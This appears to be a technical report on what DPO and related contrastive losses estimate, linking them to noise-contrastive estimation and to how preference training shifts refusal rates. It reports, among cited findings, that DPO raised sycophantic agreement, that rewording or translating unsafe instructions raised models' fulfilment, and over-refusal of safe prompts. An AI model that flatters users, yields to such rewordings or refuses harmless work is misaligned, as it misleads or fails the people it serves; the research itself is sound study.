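# What contrastive preference objectives estimate, and how this affects refusals

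## Background on preference training and refusals

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, and the loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response over the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants that followed by their data, learning framework, constraints and the model properties they target. DPO and similar losses are contrastive because the training signal comes from the difference between two responses.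 Developers use them to make models more helpful, improve their writing and teach them which requests to refuse.

### Responses, demonstrations and pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these step probabilities:

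π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy, written π. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others. Any particular long response has a tiny probability because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

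Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by raising their log-probability, token by token. This lowers the total probability of all other responses, without any information about which of them are bad and which are nearly as good. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference model, π_ref, against which the preference loss compares the policy's probabilities.

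A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y+ and a rejected response y−. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model generates both responses and people pick the better one. The pairs can also come from a fixed dataset that other models or people wrote. For safety training, a pair typically sets a refusal against an answer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers compared two sources for the chosen refusal: a curated collection of human-written refusals, and refusals that the SFT model itself produced under a special system prompt. They adopted the second.

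### Deriving the DPO loss

To turn comparisons into a loss, DPO needs a model of how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y+ preferred to y− | x) = σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

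Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards.

The second ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximises once it has a reward. For each prompt, it is

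E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the learned reward is accurate, and it discourages collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient β is the price of departing from the reference model.

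RLHF searches for the best policy by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss for the same policy in four steps.

1. Write down the optimum. Define π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where the partition function Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. With this definition the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not involve π, and the second is at its best when π = π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy.

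2. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

3. Substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, once for y+ and once for y−.

4. Cancel the partition function. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and the subtraction removes it.

What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of a policy and the reference model. Fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

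L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log [π(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)] − β log [π(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x)] ) ]

The expectation is now over the pairs in the dataset. The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of a response. It is β times the logarithm of a density ratio (one probability divided by another), which connects DPO to an older branch of statistics.

The cancellation makes the method practical, since nobody can compute a sum over every possible response. It also means that preferences reveal rewards only up to an unknown term C(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by such a term produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Applying this result requires the reward gaps between all the responses a policy could give, but a dataset with one pair per prompt supplies only one gap per prompt.

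Each gradient step pushes towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The step is larger when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### What β does

The effect of β is easiest to see in a formula that Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) derive in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. At the optimum of the DPO loss,

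π(y+ | x) / π(y− | x) = [π_ref(y+ | x) / π_ref(y− | x)] × (preference odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and people prefer the first three times out of four, which is odds of 3 to 1. With β = 5, the trained policy favours the first by only about 1.25 to 1. The ratio rises to 3 to 1 at β = 1, 9 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 59,049 to 1 at β = 0.1, so a small β can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty.

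Both ends of that range occur in practice. A safety experiment in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses β = 0.1, while *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses 5.0 for a model from the chipmaker AMD. β values are comparable only between identical losses, because a loss that averages log-probabilities over a response's length needs a larger β for the same effect. Most datasets also record only one judgment per pair, so the observed odds are infinite and the formula gives no finite target for that pair. How far the policy moves then depends heavily on the learning rate, when training stops, and what the model has learned from other pairs.

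### Who still uses these losses

In reports on open models from 2025 and 2026, DPO mostly comes between SFT and reinforcement learning, and sometimes at the very end. The research institute Ai2 trains its Olmo 3 models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the DPO stage of the reasoning version uses 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them from safety datasets, with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. AMD trains Instella-MoE in the same order, using 150,000 pairs from the same data. Index SLM's developers built over 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. Mistral instead applies an online form of DPO after reinforcement learning in its reasoning models, as *Ministral 3* (2026) describes. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium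 Technical Report* (2026) also adds online DPO as an extra alignment step, using fresh responses from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. Ai2's researchers note that most recent efforts to build open reasoning models had skipped preference tuning, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DPO can also have effects its designers didn't intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

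### Measuring refusals

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks. The model's probability of refusing a prompt x is the sum of π(y | x) over all refusals y, however they are worded. The refusal rate is the share of refusals among a model's responses to a set of prompts. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, typically those that resemble harmful ones.

These definitions leave open what counts as declining, and the main benchmarks define it differently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. It counts a response as fulfilment if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the request, even after an apology or an ethical warning. It counts everything else as a refusal, including gibberish. Most models therefore appear safer when the researchers disguise the instructions in ciphers,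 because the models output nonsense after failing to decode them.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse safe prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Responses are sorted into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which is any mixture of the two. A response that begins with "I cannot help with that" and then provides help counts as a partial refusal in XSTest and a fulfilment in SORRY-Bench. Many keyword detectors would classify it as a refusal.

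Hand-labelling is slow, so most studies use an automated judge, and the choice of judge affects the results. Xie and colleagues tested judges against 4,400 human labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 37.3, prompting GPT-4o scored 78.9, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels scored 81.0. They adopted the Mistral model. Röttger and colleagues also found that string matching differed from human labels. Annotators found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, while string matching gave a single refusal rate of 48.4%. String matching also misclassified a GPT-4 answer that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, so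 crude detectors can still be used to compare models, though not to measure precise refusal rates.

Some experiments still use crude refusal detectors. The safety experiment with β = 0.1 detects refusals by matching fixed patterns in the first 400 characters of each response, so *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* describes its result on toxic prompts as a measure of refusal behaviour, not semantic safety. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) applies the WildGuard classifier to XSTest responses. WildGuard labels refusal and harm separately, which is sensible because a response that does not refuse may still fail to comply.

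The decoding method can also make the measured refusal rate differ from the underlying probability. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the most likely token at every step, so it gives one fixed response per prompt. A model that would refuse 60% of the time when sampled can then get the same score as one that would refuse 99% of the time.

A single refusal rate is also a poor measure of whether a model refuses the right prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured two errors in 21 open-weight models: the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe content. The two were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, for example, Llama-3-8B refused about 11% of the benign prompts and produced unsafe content on only 0.3% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused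 almost no benign prompts but produced unsafe content on nearly 30% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both errors below 1%, while Airavata-7B refused two in five benign prompts and still produced unsafe content on almost 12% of the toxic ones. The over-refusal rates were similar under the study's two judges, but the unsafe-content rates varied substantially and so are less reliable.

Refusals also depend on wording in ways that a list of training prompts can hardly cover. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 XSTest prompts that placed violent words in an explicitly safe context, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, a reliance on alarming words over their context. Changes in wording or language can also lead models to fulfill more unsafe instructions. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the unsafe instructions in plain form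 and 95% when the researchers rewrote them using a persuasion technique called misrepresentation. Llama-3-8B went from 22% to 60% when they translated the instructions into Malayalam.

A refusal rate adds up the probability of every way of refusing, and users care about it on every prompt they might send. The DPO loss only compares pairs of responses to prompts in the dataset, and Z(x), the one quantity in its derivation that sums over all responses, cancels out. This mismatch can have large effects. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. How much does a loss computed only from pairs determine the model's probability of refusing on each prompt?

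## Noise-contrastive estimation and density ratios

Statisticians faced the problem of uncomputable sums long before language models were trained on preferences. Many statistical models are unnormalised, meaning they give each outcome y a positive score φ(y), higher for likelier outcomes, but the scores need not sum to one. Dividing each score by their total, the partition function Z, would give probabilities, but for sentences or images Z is infeasible to compute, as it was for DPO.

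Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. It fails if the normalising constant Z is ignored. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) shows why with the bell curve φ(y) = exp(−y²/2σ²). A wider curve gives every point a higher score, so maximising the scores alone sends σ to infinity whatever the data. In the full likelihood, Z also grows with σ, which offsets the higher scores and keeps σ finite.

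Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) uses a second set of samples to keep the model from scoring everything highly. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed mixing the real data with artificial noise and training a classifier, built from the model's scores, to tell them apart. A model that scored everything highly would misclassify noise as data. The noise can come from an earlier model or any other distribution that is easy to sample. In this report, "contrast distribution" means the distribution that the noise comes from.

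### Binary NCE

Let p be the distribution of the data and q that of the noise, and suppose the mixture contains ν noise samples for every real one. An outcome y then turns up as a real sample in proportion to p(y) and as noise in proportion to νq(y). By Bayes' rule,

P(real | y) = p(y) / [p(y) + νq(y)]

The odds that y is real are p(y)/νq(y), so the log-odds are

log [p(y)/q(y)] − log ν

Training a classifier with the logistic loss leads to this same value. Write s(y) for the probability that the classifier assigns to "real". The loss is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the correct label, and the outcome y contributes

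−p(y) log s(y) − νq(y) log(1 − s(y))

Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero gives p(y)/s(y) = νq(y)/(1 − s(y)), which rearranges to the formula from Bayes' rule. Therefore, with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, adding log ν to the classifier's log-odds gives the log of the density ratio p/q for every outcome.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen model the data by writing the classifier's log-odds as log φ(y) + c − log q(y) − log ν, where c is an extra parameter. At the optimum e^c φ(y) = p(y), so c equals −log Z, and training has estimated a normalizing constant that could not be computed directly. This method requires a formula for q as well as samples from it, whereas learning the ratio alone requires only samples from both distributions.

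A small example has two outcomes, A and B, with data probabilities p = (0.8, 0.2) and noise probabilities q = (0.5, 0.5). In 1,000 data samples and 1,000 noise samples, A appears about 800 and 500 times, and B about 200 and 500 times. The odds that a sample is data rather than noise are therefore about 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which are the density ratios p/q. With 3,000 noise samples, the odds fall to 0.53 and 0.13, and multiplying by the noise-to-data ratio, ν = 3, restores the density ratios. Multiplying those by q gives 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to one even though the loss doesn't require it.

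Binary NCE determines each ratio separately. Doubling both ratios would leave their quotient unchanged but increase the loss, because the classifier would then put the chance that an A is real at 76%, when the true share in the balanced mixture is 62%.

### Ranking NCE

Ranking NCE, also known as InfoNCE, replaces the yes-or-no question with a choice. For a prompt x, draw one real response from p(y | x) and K noise responses from q(y | x), shuffle them, and train a model to pick out the real one. The probability of drawing the responses y₀ to y_K with y_k as the real one is p(y_k | x) times the product of q(y_j | x) over all the others. Dividing by the sum of these probabilities over every possible position of the real response, and cancelling the common factors of q, gives

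P(y_k is real | x, y₀, …, y_K) = r(x, y_k) / Σ_j r(x, y_j), where r(x, y) = p(y | x)/q(y | x)

The model replaces r(x, y) with exp f(x, y), where f is a learned score, and training maximises the log-probability of the correct choice. As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same quantity C(x) to the scores of all responses changes nothing, because the factor exp C(x) cancels from the fraction. The best achievable score is therefore

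f(x, y) = log [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] + C(x), with C(x) arbitrary

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that two scoring functions give the same choice probabilities on every possible group exactly when their difference depends on x alone. With a single noise response, the probability of the correct choice is σ(f(x, y₀) − f(x, y₁)), which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula behind DPO.

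In the example with A and B, if we draw one real and one noise sample, they have the same outcome half the time and then provide no information. The real sample is A and the noise sample is B with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the reverse has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When the two differ, the odds that A is the real one are therefore 4 to 1. Ranking NCE recovers these odds, which equal the quotient of the density ratios 1.6 and 0.4, but not the ratios themselves. Ratios of 4 and 1, or 0.04 and 0.01, would fit equally well.

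Anyone who knows q can still recover p, because p's probabilities must sum to one. Multiplying the relative scores 4 and 1 by q gives 2 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives 0.8 and 0.2. This requires a correct relative score for every outcome, which is easy to get for two outcomes but much harder for all the texts a model could write.

### When each form is consistent

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true answer as the data grow. Both forms of NCE can be consistent with only one noise sample per real sample, but they need different assumptions when the model is conditional. A conditional model gives a separate distribution for each prompt x, with its own constant Z(x).

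Ma and Collins show that Z(x) can vary freely between prompts under ranking NCE, because Z(x) cancels along with C(x). Binary NCE with a single parameter c requires Z(x) to be the same for every prompt, which is called self-normalisation. This imposes one constraint per prompt on a model with a limited number of parameters. In a language model that predicts the next word from the previous k words, the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with k.

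Ma and Collins also construct a case in which binary NCE fails. Two prompts are equally common, and each has two possible answers. The model has one parameter for the score of the first answer to the first prompt and another for the score shared by the other three prompt–answer pairs. Their true values are 1 and 3, so the first prompt's answers have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, with Z = 4, and the second prompt's answers each have probability 1/2, with Z = 6.

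With uniform noise, binary NCE fits one shared parameter to the probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, and the best fit is their average, 7/12. The estimated odds between the first prompt's answers are then 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, instead of the true 1 to 3, and more data would not correct this error. Ranking NCE compares answers only within a prompt, so it only has to match odds of 1 to 3 for the first prompt and 1 to 1 for the second, and the true parameters satisfy both.

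One fix is to give every prompt its own constant, but this adds many parameters. According to Ma and Collins, Mnih and Teh did this for language models in 2012, then found that setting all the constants to zero worked well, but did not explain why. It probably worked because a flexible enough network can learn scores with a nearly constant Z(x).

Experiments on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, support that explanation. Ma and Collins measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their largest network reached 78.4 with maximum likelihood, 77.5 with ranking NCE and 75.9 with binary NCE, using 1,600 noise words per real word for both NCE forms. Binary NCE did best despite its stronger assumption. When they added a penalty that pushed Z(x) towards one, ranking NCE did better than binary NCE, at 75.0 against 75.7. Training for self-normalisation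 is therefore useful even with a loss that doesn't need it for consistency.

### Other losses with the same optimum

The logistic loss is one of many that recover a density ratio. Gutmann and Hirayama (2012), in *Bregman divergence as general framework to estimate unnormalized statistical models*, derive a whole family from a strictly convex function Ψ, one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The Bregman divergence between numbers a and b is

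d(a, b) = Ψ(a) − Ψ(b) − Ψ′(b)(a − b)

This is the height of the curve at a above the tangent line drawn at b. It is positive unless a = b. Now let a be the true ratio p(y)/q(y) and b the model's ratio r(y), and average the divergence over noise samples. (For simplicity, take ν = 1.) The unknown ratio appears only where q multiplies it, and q × p/q = p. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore

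E_q[ r Ψ′(r) − Ψ(r) ] − E_p[ Ψ′(r) ]

We can estimate both averages from samples alone, and every choice of Ψ gives the same minimizer, r = p/q. Three common choices give the logistic loss, the unconstrained Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) loss, and the least-squares loss.

| Loss | Ψ(u) | Quantity to minimise | Weight of a small error in log r(y) | Weight of A relative to B |
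|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | u log u − (1 + u) log(1 + u) | −E_p[log(r/(1 + r))] + E_q[log(1 + r)] | pq/(p + q) | 2.2 |
| KLIEP | u log u | −E_p[log r] + E_q[r] | p | 4 |
| Least squares | u²/2 | −E_p[r] + ½E_q[r²] | p²/q | 16 |

The weights come from approximating each loss near its minimum. A 10% error in the ratio for A adds about twice as much to the logistic loss as the same error for B, and 16 times as much to the least-squares loss. Least squares gives most of its weight to outcomes that are much more common in the data than in the noise. The logistic loss gives large weight only to outcomes that have substantial probability under both distributions.

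These differences affect the estimated ratios when the model cannot reach the shared optimum. Suppose a model must give A some ratio t and B the ratio 1/t, while the true ratios are still 1.6 and 0.4. Minimising the logistic loss gives 1.86 and 0.54, KLIEP gives 1.77 and 0.57, and least squares gives 1.67 and 0.60. Least squares is closest to the true ratio for A, and the logistic loss is closest for B.

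When the model can reach the optimum, the losses differ only in how much their estimates vary from sample to sample. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023) reviews a proof that, for any given noise, the logistic loss has the lowest error of the family with large samples. The logistic loss is also numerically stable, because it turns extreme ratios into probabilities between 0 and 1. KLIEP is more fragile because, when only the normalising constant is unknown, it reduces to importance sampling, whose error can become infinite if the noise produces extreme outcomes too rarely.

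All these divergences add up errors one outcome at a time. *Unified estimation framework for unnormalized models with statistical efficiency* (2019) also considers divergences that do not, including the pseudo-spherical divergence. This divergence is zero whenever two functions are proportional, so a loss based on it recovers a ratio only up to a constant factor, much as ranking NCE does. *Parameter Estimation for Unnormalized Discrete Models via Empirically Localized Deformed Bregman Divergence* (2026) develops a variant of this family for models over very large discrete sets.

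### Choosing the noise

With unlimited data, NCE recovers the same p from any noise distribution q for which q(y) is positive wherever p(y) is. If B never appeared in the noise, every B in the training data would be a real sample, and training would push B's log-odds up without limit. The loss has no term for outputs that have zero probability under both distributions, so their scores depend only on how the model generalises.

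The noise drops out only because the classifier's formula includes q. A score trained without that correction estimates log p/q, which changes whenever q does. For example, Ma and Collins explain that if the word-embedding method word2vec draws noise words in proportion to their overall frequencies p(y), its score for a word y near a word x estimates log [p(y | x)/p(y)], up to a constant. This measures how much more often y occurs near x than it does overall, not how likely y is near x.

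With limited data, the choice of noise affects accuracy. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) showed that, with any valid noise, NCE approaches the accuracy of maximum likelihood as ν, the number of noise samples per real sample, grows. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error is (1 + 1/ν) times the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest error any unbiased estimator can reach. That is twice the bound when ν = 1 and 1.1 times the bound when ν = 10.

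The noise that gives the most accurate estimates can have a different distribution from the data. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) calculates which noise minimises the estimation error. For estimating the variance of a Gaussian centred on zero, with equal numbers of real and noise samples, the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. Many researchers had assumed that noise should resemble the data because that makes the classification harder. Generative adversarial networks use the same idea, training a generator to produce samples that a classifier can't distinguish from data.

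The reason is that some outcomes reveal more about a parameter than others. When nearly all samples are noise, or when the noise is already close to the data, the best noise for estimating a single parameter θ is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × |∂ log p(y)/∂θ|

The second factor measures how strongly the log-probability of y responds to a change in the parameter. For a bell curve with variance θ, it is proportional to |y² − θ|, which vanishes one standard deviation from the centre. A slightly wider curve has almost the same height there, so noise samples at that point give almost no information about the variance. If only the normalising constant is unknown, the log-probability of every outcome responds equally and the formula gives q = p, so the traditional advice is right in that case.

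The best share of noise also generally differs from half. For a fixed total number of samples, an even split is best when q = p, but the best share was below half in most of the cases with other noise distributions that Chehab and colleagues examined. These results are hard to apply directly because the ideal noise depends on the distribution that the researcher is trying to estimate. The 2023 paper by Chehab and colleagues also concludes that the gain over q = p can be modest.

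A more practical approach is to fit a model, use its samples as the next round's noise, and repeat. Gutmann and colleagues report that in simulations this gave more accurate estimates than fixed noise, because each round concentrates on features of the data that the model has not yet captured. In the extreme case, the noise comes from the current model at every training step. The classifier then starts each step at chance, all samples get equal weight, and for a normalised model the average step points in the same direction as a maximum-likelihood step.

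### Distributions that barely overlap

NCE works poorly when the data and noise distributions are very different, a situation researchers call the density chasm. The logistic weight in the table, pq/(p + q), is smaller than both p and q, so if every outcome is rare under at least one of the distributions, errors in the estimated ratio hardly change the loss.

*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect on two bell curves with variance 1 and means a distance R apart. A model that starts at the noise distribution has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The lowest possible loss is between half and twice exp(−R²/8). At R = 10 this is a few millionths, and near the optimum an error of 0.1 in the parameters changes the loss by less than one millionth. The slope is just as small over a wide region around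 the optimum. Gradient descent and Newton's method with standard step sizes therefore need a number of steps that grows exponentially with R². This holds even with exact gradients, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem.

A classifier can be highly accurate even when its estimate of the density ratio is poor. Gutmann and Hirayama point out that classifying with the fewest errors requires only the boundary where the two kinds of sample are equally likely, while estimating the ratio requires its value everywhere. In the example with R = 10, a classifier with a boundary near the midpoint is almost perfectly accurate, even if its scores on either side are far too large or too small. Ranking NCE has the same weakness, because once the real sample's score is well above those of the noise samples, widening the gap barely changes the loss.

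In *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues associate the problem with KL divergences above tens of nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Long texts easily reach this level because differences add up over tokens. Two language models that differ by an average of 0.2 nats per token differ by 40 nats over a 200-token response.

One remedy, which Rhodes and colleagues introduced in 2020, is to place a chain of intermediate distributions between data and noise, each close to its neighbours, and multiply the estimated ratios between them. Liu and colleagues instead give every gradient step the same length, however flat the loss, and replace the logistic loss with an exponential one. For a broad class of standard distributions, the number of steps needed then grows only polynomially with the distance between the parameters of data and noise.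 Steps of equal length also sped up training on images of handwritten digits. However, the exponential loss can be numerically unstable, especially when the distributions are far apart.

Yu and colleagues keep the logistic form but multiply the weight of the noise by M. As M grows, the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood, and training no longer stalls as the classifier improves. With n samples, the squared error from using a finite M falls as 1/M², but the sampling variance can grow as M²/n. The best M is therefore an intermediate value, which the analysis predicts will grow no faster than the square root of n.

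## What the DPO loss estimates

Ranking NCE with a single noise sample and the Bradley–Terry model lead to the same formula, so the DPO loss has two statistical interpretations. Both start from one calculation. Take a prompt x and two responses y and y′. Suppose the dataset contains a pairs in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one, and b pairs in the opposite order. If d is the implicit reward of y minus that of y′, these pairs contribute

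−a log σ(d) − b log σ(−d)

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) = a/(a + b), or d = log(a/b). With unlimited data and a model able to fit it, DPO therefore makes the gap in implicit reward between two responses equal to the log-odds of the two orders.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the share a/(a + b) the conditional preference distribution. It is defined for any set of pairs, but its meaning depends on how the pairs were produced. We can distinguish two readings. In the rater reading, both responses come from one source and a rater decides their order. In the source reading, the chosen response comes from one distribution, p+, and the rejected response from another, p−.

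### The rater reading

Suppose some process proposes the pair of responses y and y′ with probability q, and a rater picks the better one. The two possible rankings occur in proportion to q × P(y preferred) and q × P(y′ preferred), so q cancels from the odds. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, the log-odds that the rater prefers y are r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The implicit reward then equals r up to an unknown function of the prompt, C(x), and the optimal policy is π ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), as in RLHF.

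*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimum is the same for every proposal distribution that gives all pairs a positive probability. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and an answer, and a rater prefers the refusal three times out of four. If the model that generates both responses in each pair refuses half the time, half of the pairs contain one refusal and one answer. If it refuses 10% of the time, only 18% do. The rater prefers the refusal in these mixed pairs by 3 to 1 in both cases, so the model's refusal rate affects how quickly the estimate converges but not its final value.

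Dumoulin and colleagues also describe the rater's taste as a probability distribution p*. Under the Luce choice rule, the rater picks y over y′ with probability p*(y)/[p*(y) + p*(y′)], which is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log p*. The DPO optimum is then

π ∝ π_ref · (p*)^(1/β)

In experiments with a synthetic rater whose p* had two peaks, policies trained with β set to 1, 4 and 16 matched this formula. However, the same choices could come from a rater who judges how much each response improves on what the reference model would write. If the rater judges this way, the optimum is p* itself. No amount of preference data can distinguish between these two descriptions of the rater.

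In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with a version that leaves π_ref out of the implicit reward. From this indirect evidence, they conclude that preferences in instruction-following datasets are better described as reflecting the change needed to get from the reference model to the target.

The rater reading requires a single reward that explains all the choices, so it fails when raters disagree. In one of Dumoulin and colleagues' examples, one person likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. The first person prefers lukewarm coffee to hot, and the second prefers it to iced, so the trained model serves lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. Similarly, when one synthetic rater preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the trained language model wrote many sentences of medium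 length.

The Luce rule is also a strange model of how people judge text, because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. When Dumoulin and colleagues used a model trained only on long sentences as p*, the resulting rater preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time.

Most datasets don't show the odds a/b for individual pairs, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes. A model can therefore learn that a preference is mild only by generalising across similar pairs with conflicting labels.

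### The source reading

Now suppose that no rater is involved. The chosen response comes from p+ and the rejected response comes independently from p−. The chance of getting y as chosen and y′ as rejected is p+(y | x) p−(y′ | x), and the chance of the reverse is p+(y′ | x) p−(y | x). The log-odds are therefore

log [p+(y | x)/p−(y | x)] − log [p+(y′ | x)/p−(y′ | x)]

The best score for a response is log [p+(y | x)/p−(y | x)] + C(x), exactly as in ranking NCE with p− as the contrast distribution. DPO writes this score as β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Equating the two, dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

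π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [p+(y | x)/p−(y | x)]^(1/β)

where C(x) has become part of the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove this result without assuming that anyone's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that the same policy maximises

E[ log (p+/p−) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses from π. This is the RLHF objective with log(p+/p−) as the reward. Whatever the chosen source does more often than the rejected source earns a positive reward, including habits of length and format that nobody judged to be better.

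Refusing can be one of those habits. Suppose the chosen source refuses a prompt 50% of the time and the rejected source 20% of the time. The density ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a refusal and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an answer. Their quotient is 4, so training multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by 4^(1/β). If the rejected source refused 40% of the time instead, the quotient would be 1.5. The quantity DPO estimates here therefore depends on the distribution of rejected responses, whereas in the rater reading the source of the responses cancels out.

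Some special cases show how the formula behaves:

- If p− = π_ref and β = 1, the reference model cancels and π = p+. In the example, the reference model refuses 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, so the trained policy refuses 50% of the time, like the chosen source.
- If p+ = p−, the ratio is 1 for every response and π = π_ref. The policy learns nothing, however good the responses are.
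- If p− = π_ref but β is not 1, then π ∝ (p+)^(1/β) · (π_ref)^(1 − 1/β). With β = 5 the policy refuses about 25% of the time, which is between the reference model and the chosen source. With β = 0.5 it refuses 80% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.99%.
- If p+ = π_ref, the policy moves away from the rejected source. With β = 1 and a reference model that refuses 50% of the time, the trained policy refuses 80% of the time, although the chosen responses contain nothing new to it.

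The last case is common because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO. At the ideal optimum in this case, the policy can move well beyond the chosen source, away from the rejected one. This qualifies the conclusion Pan and colleagues draw from the first case, that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

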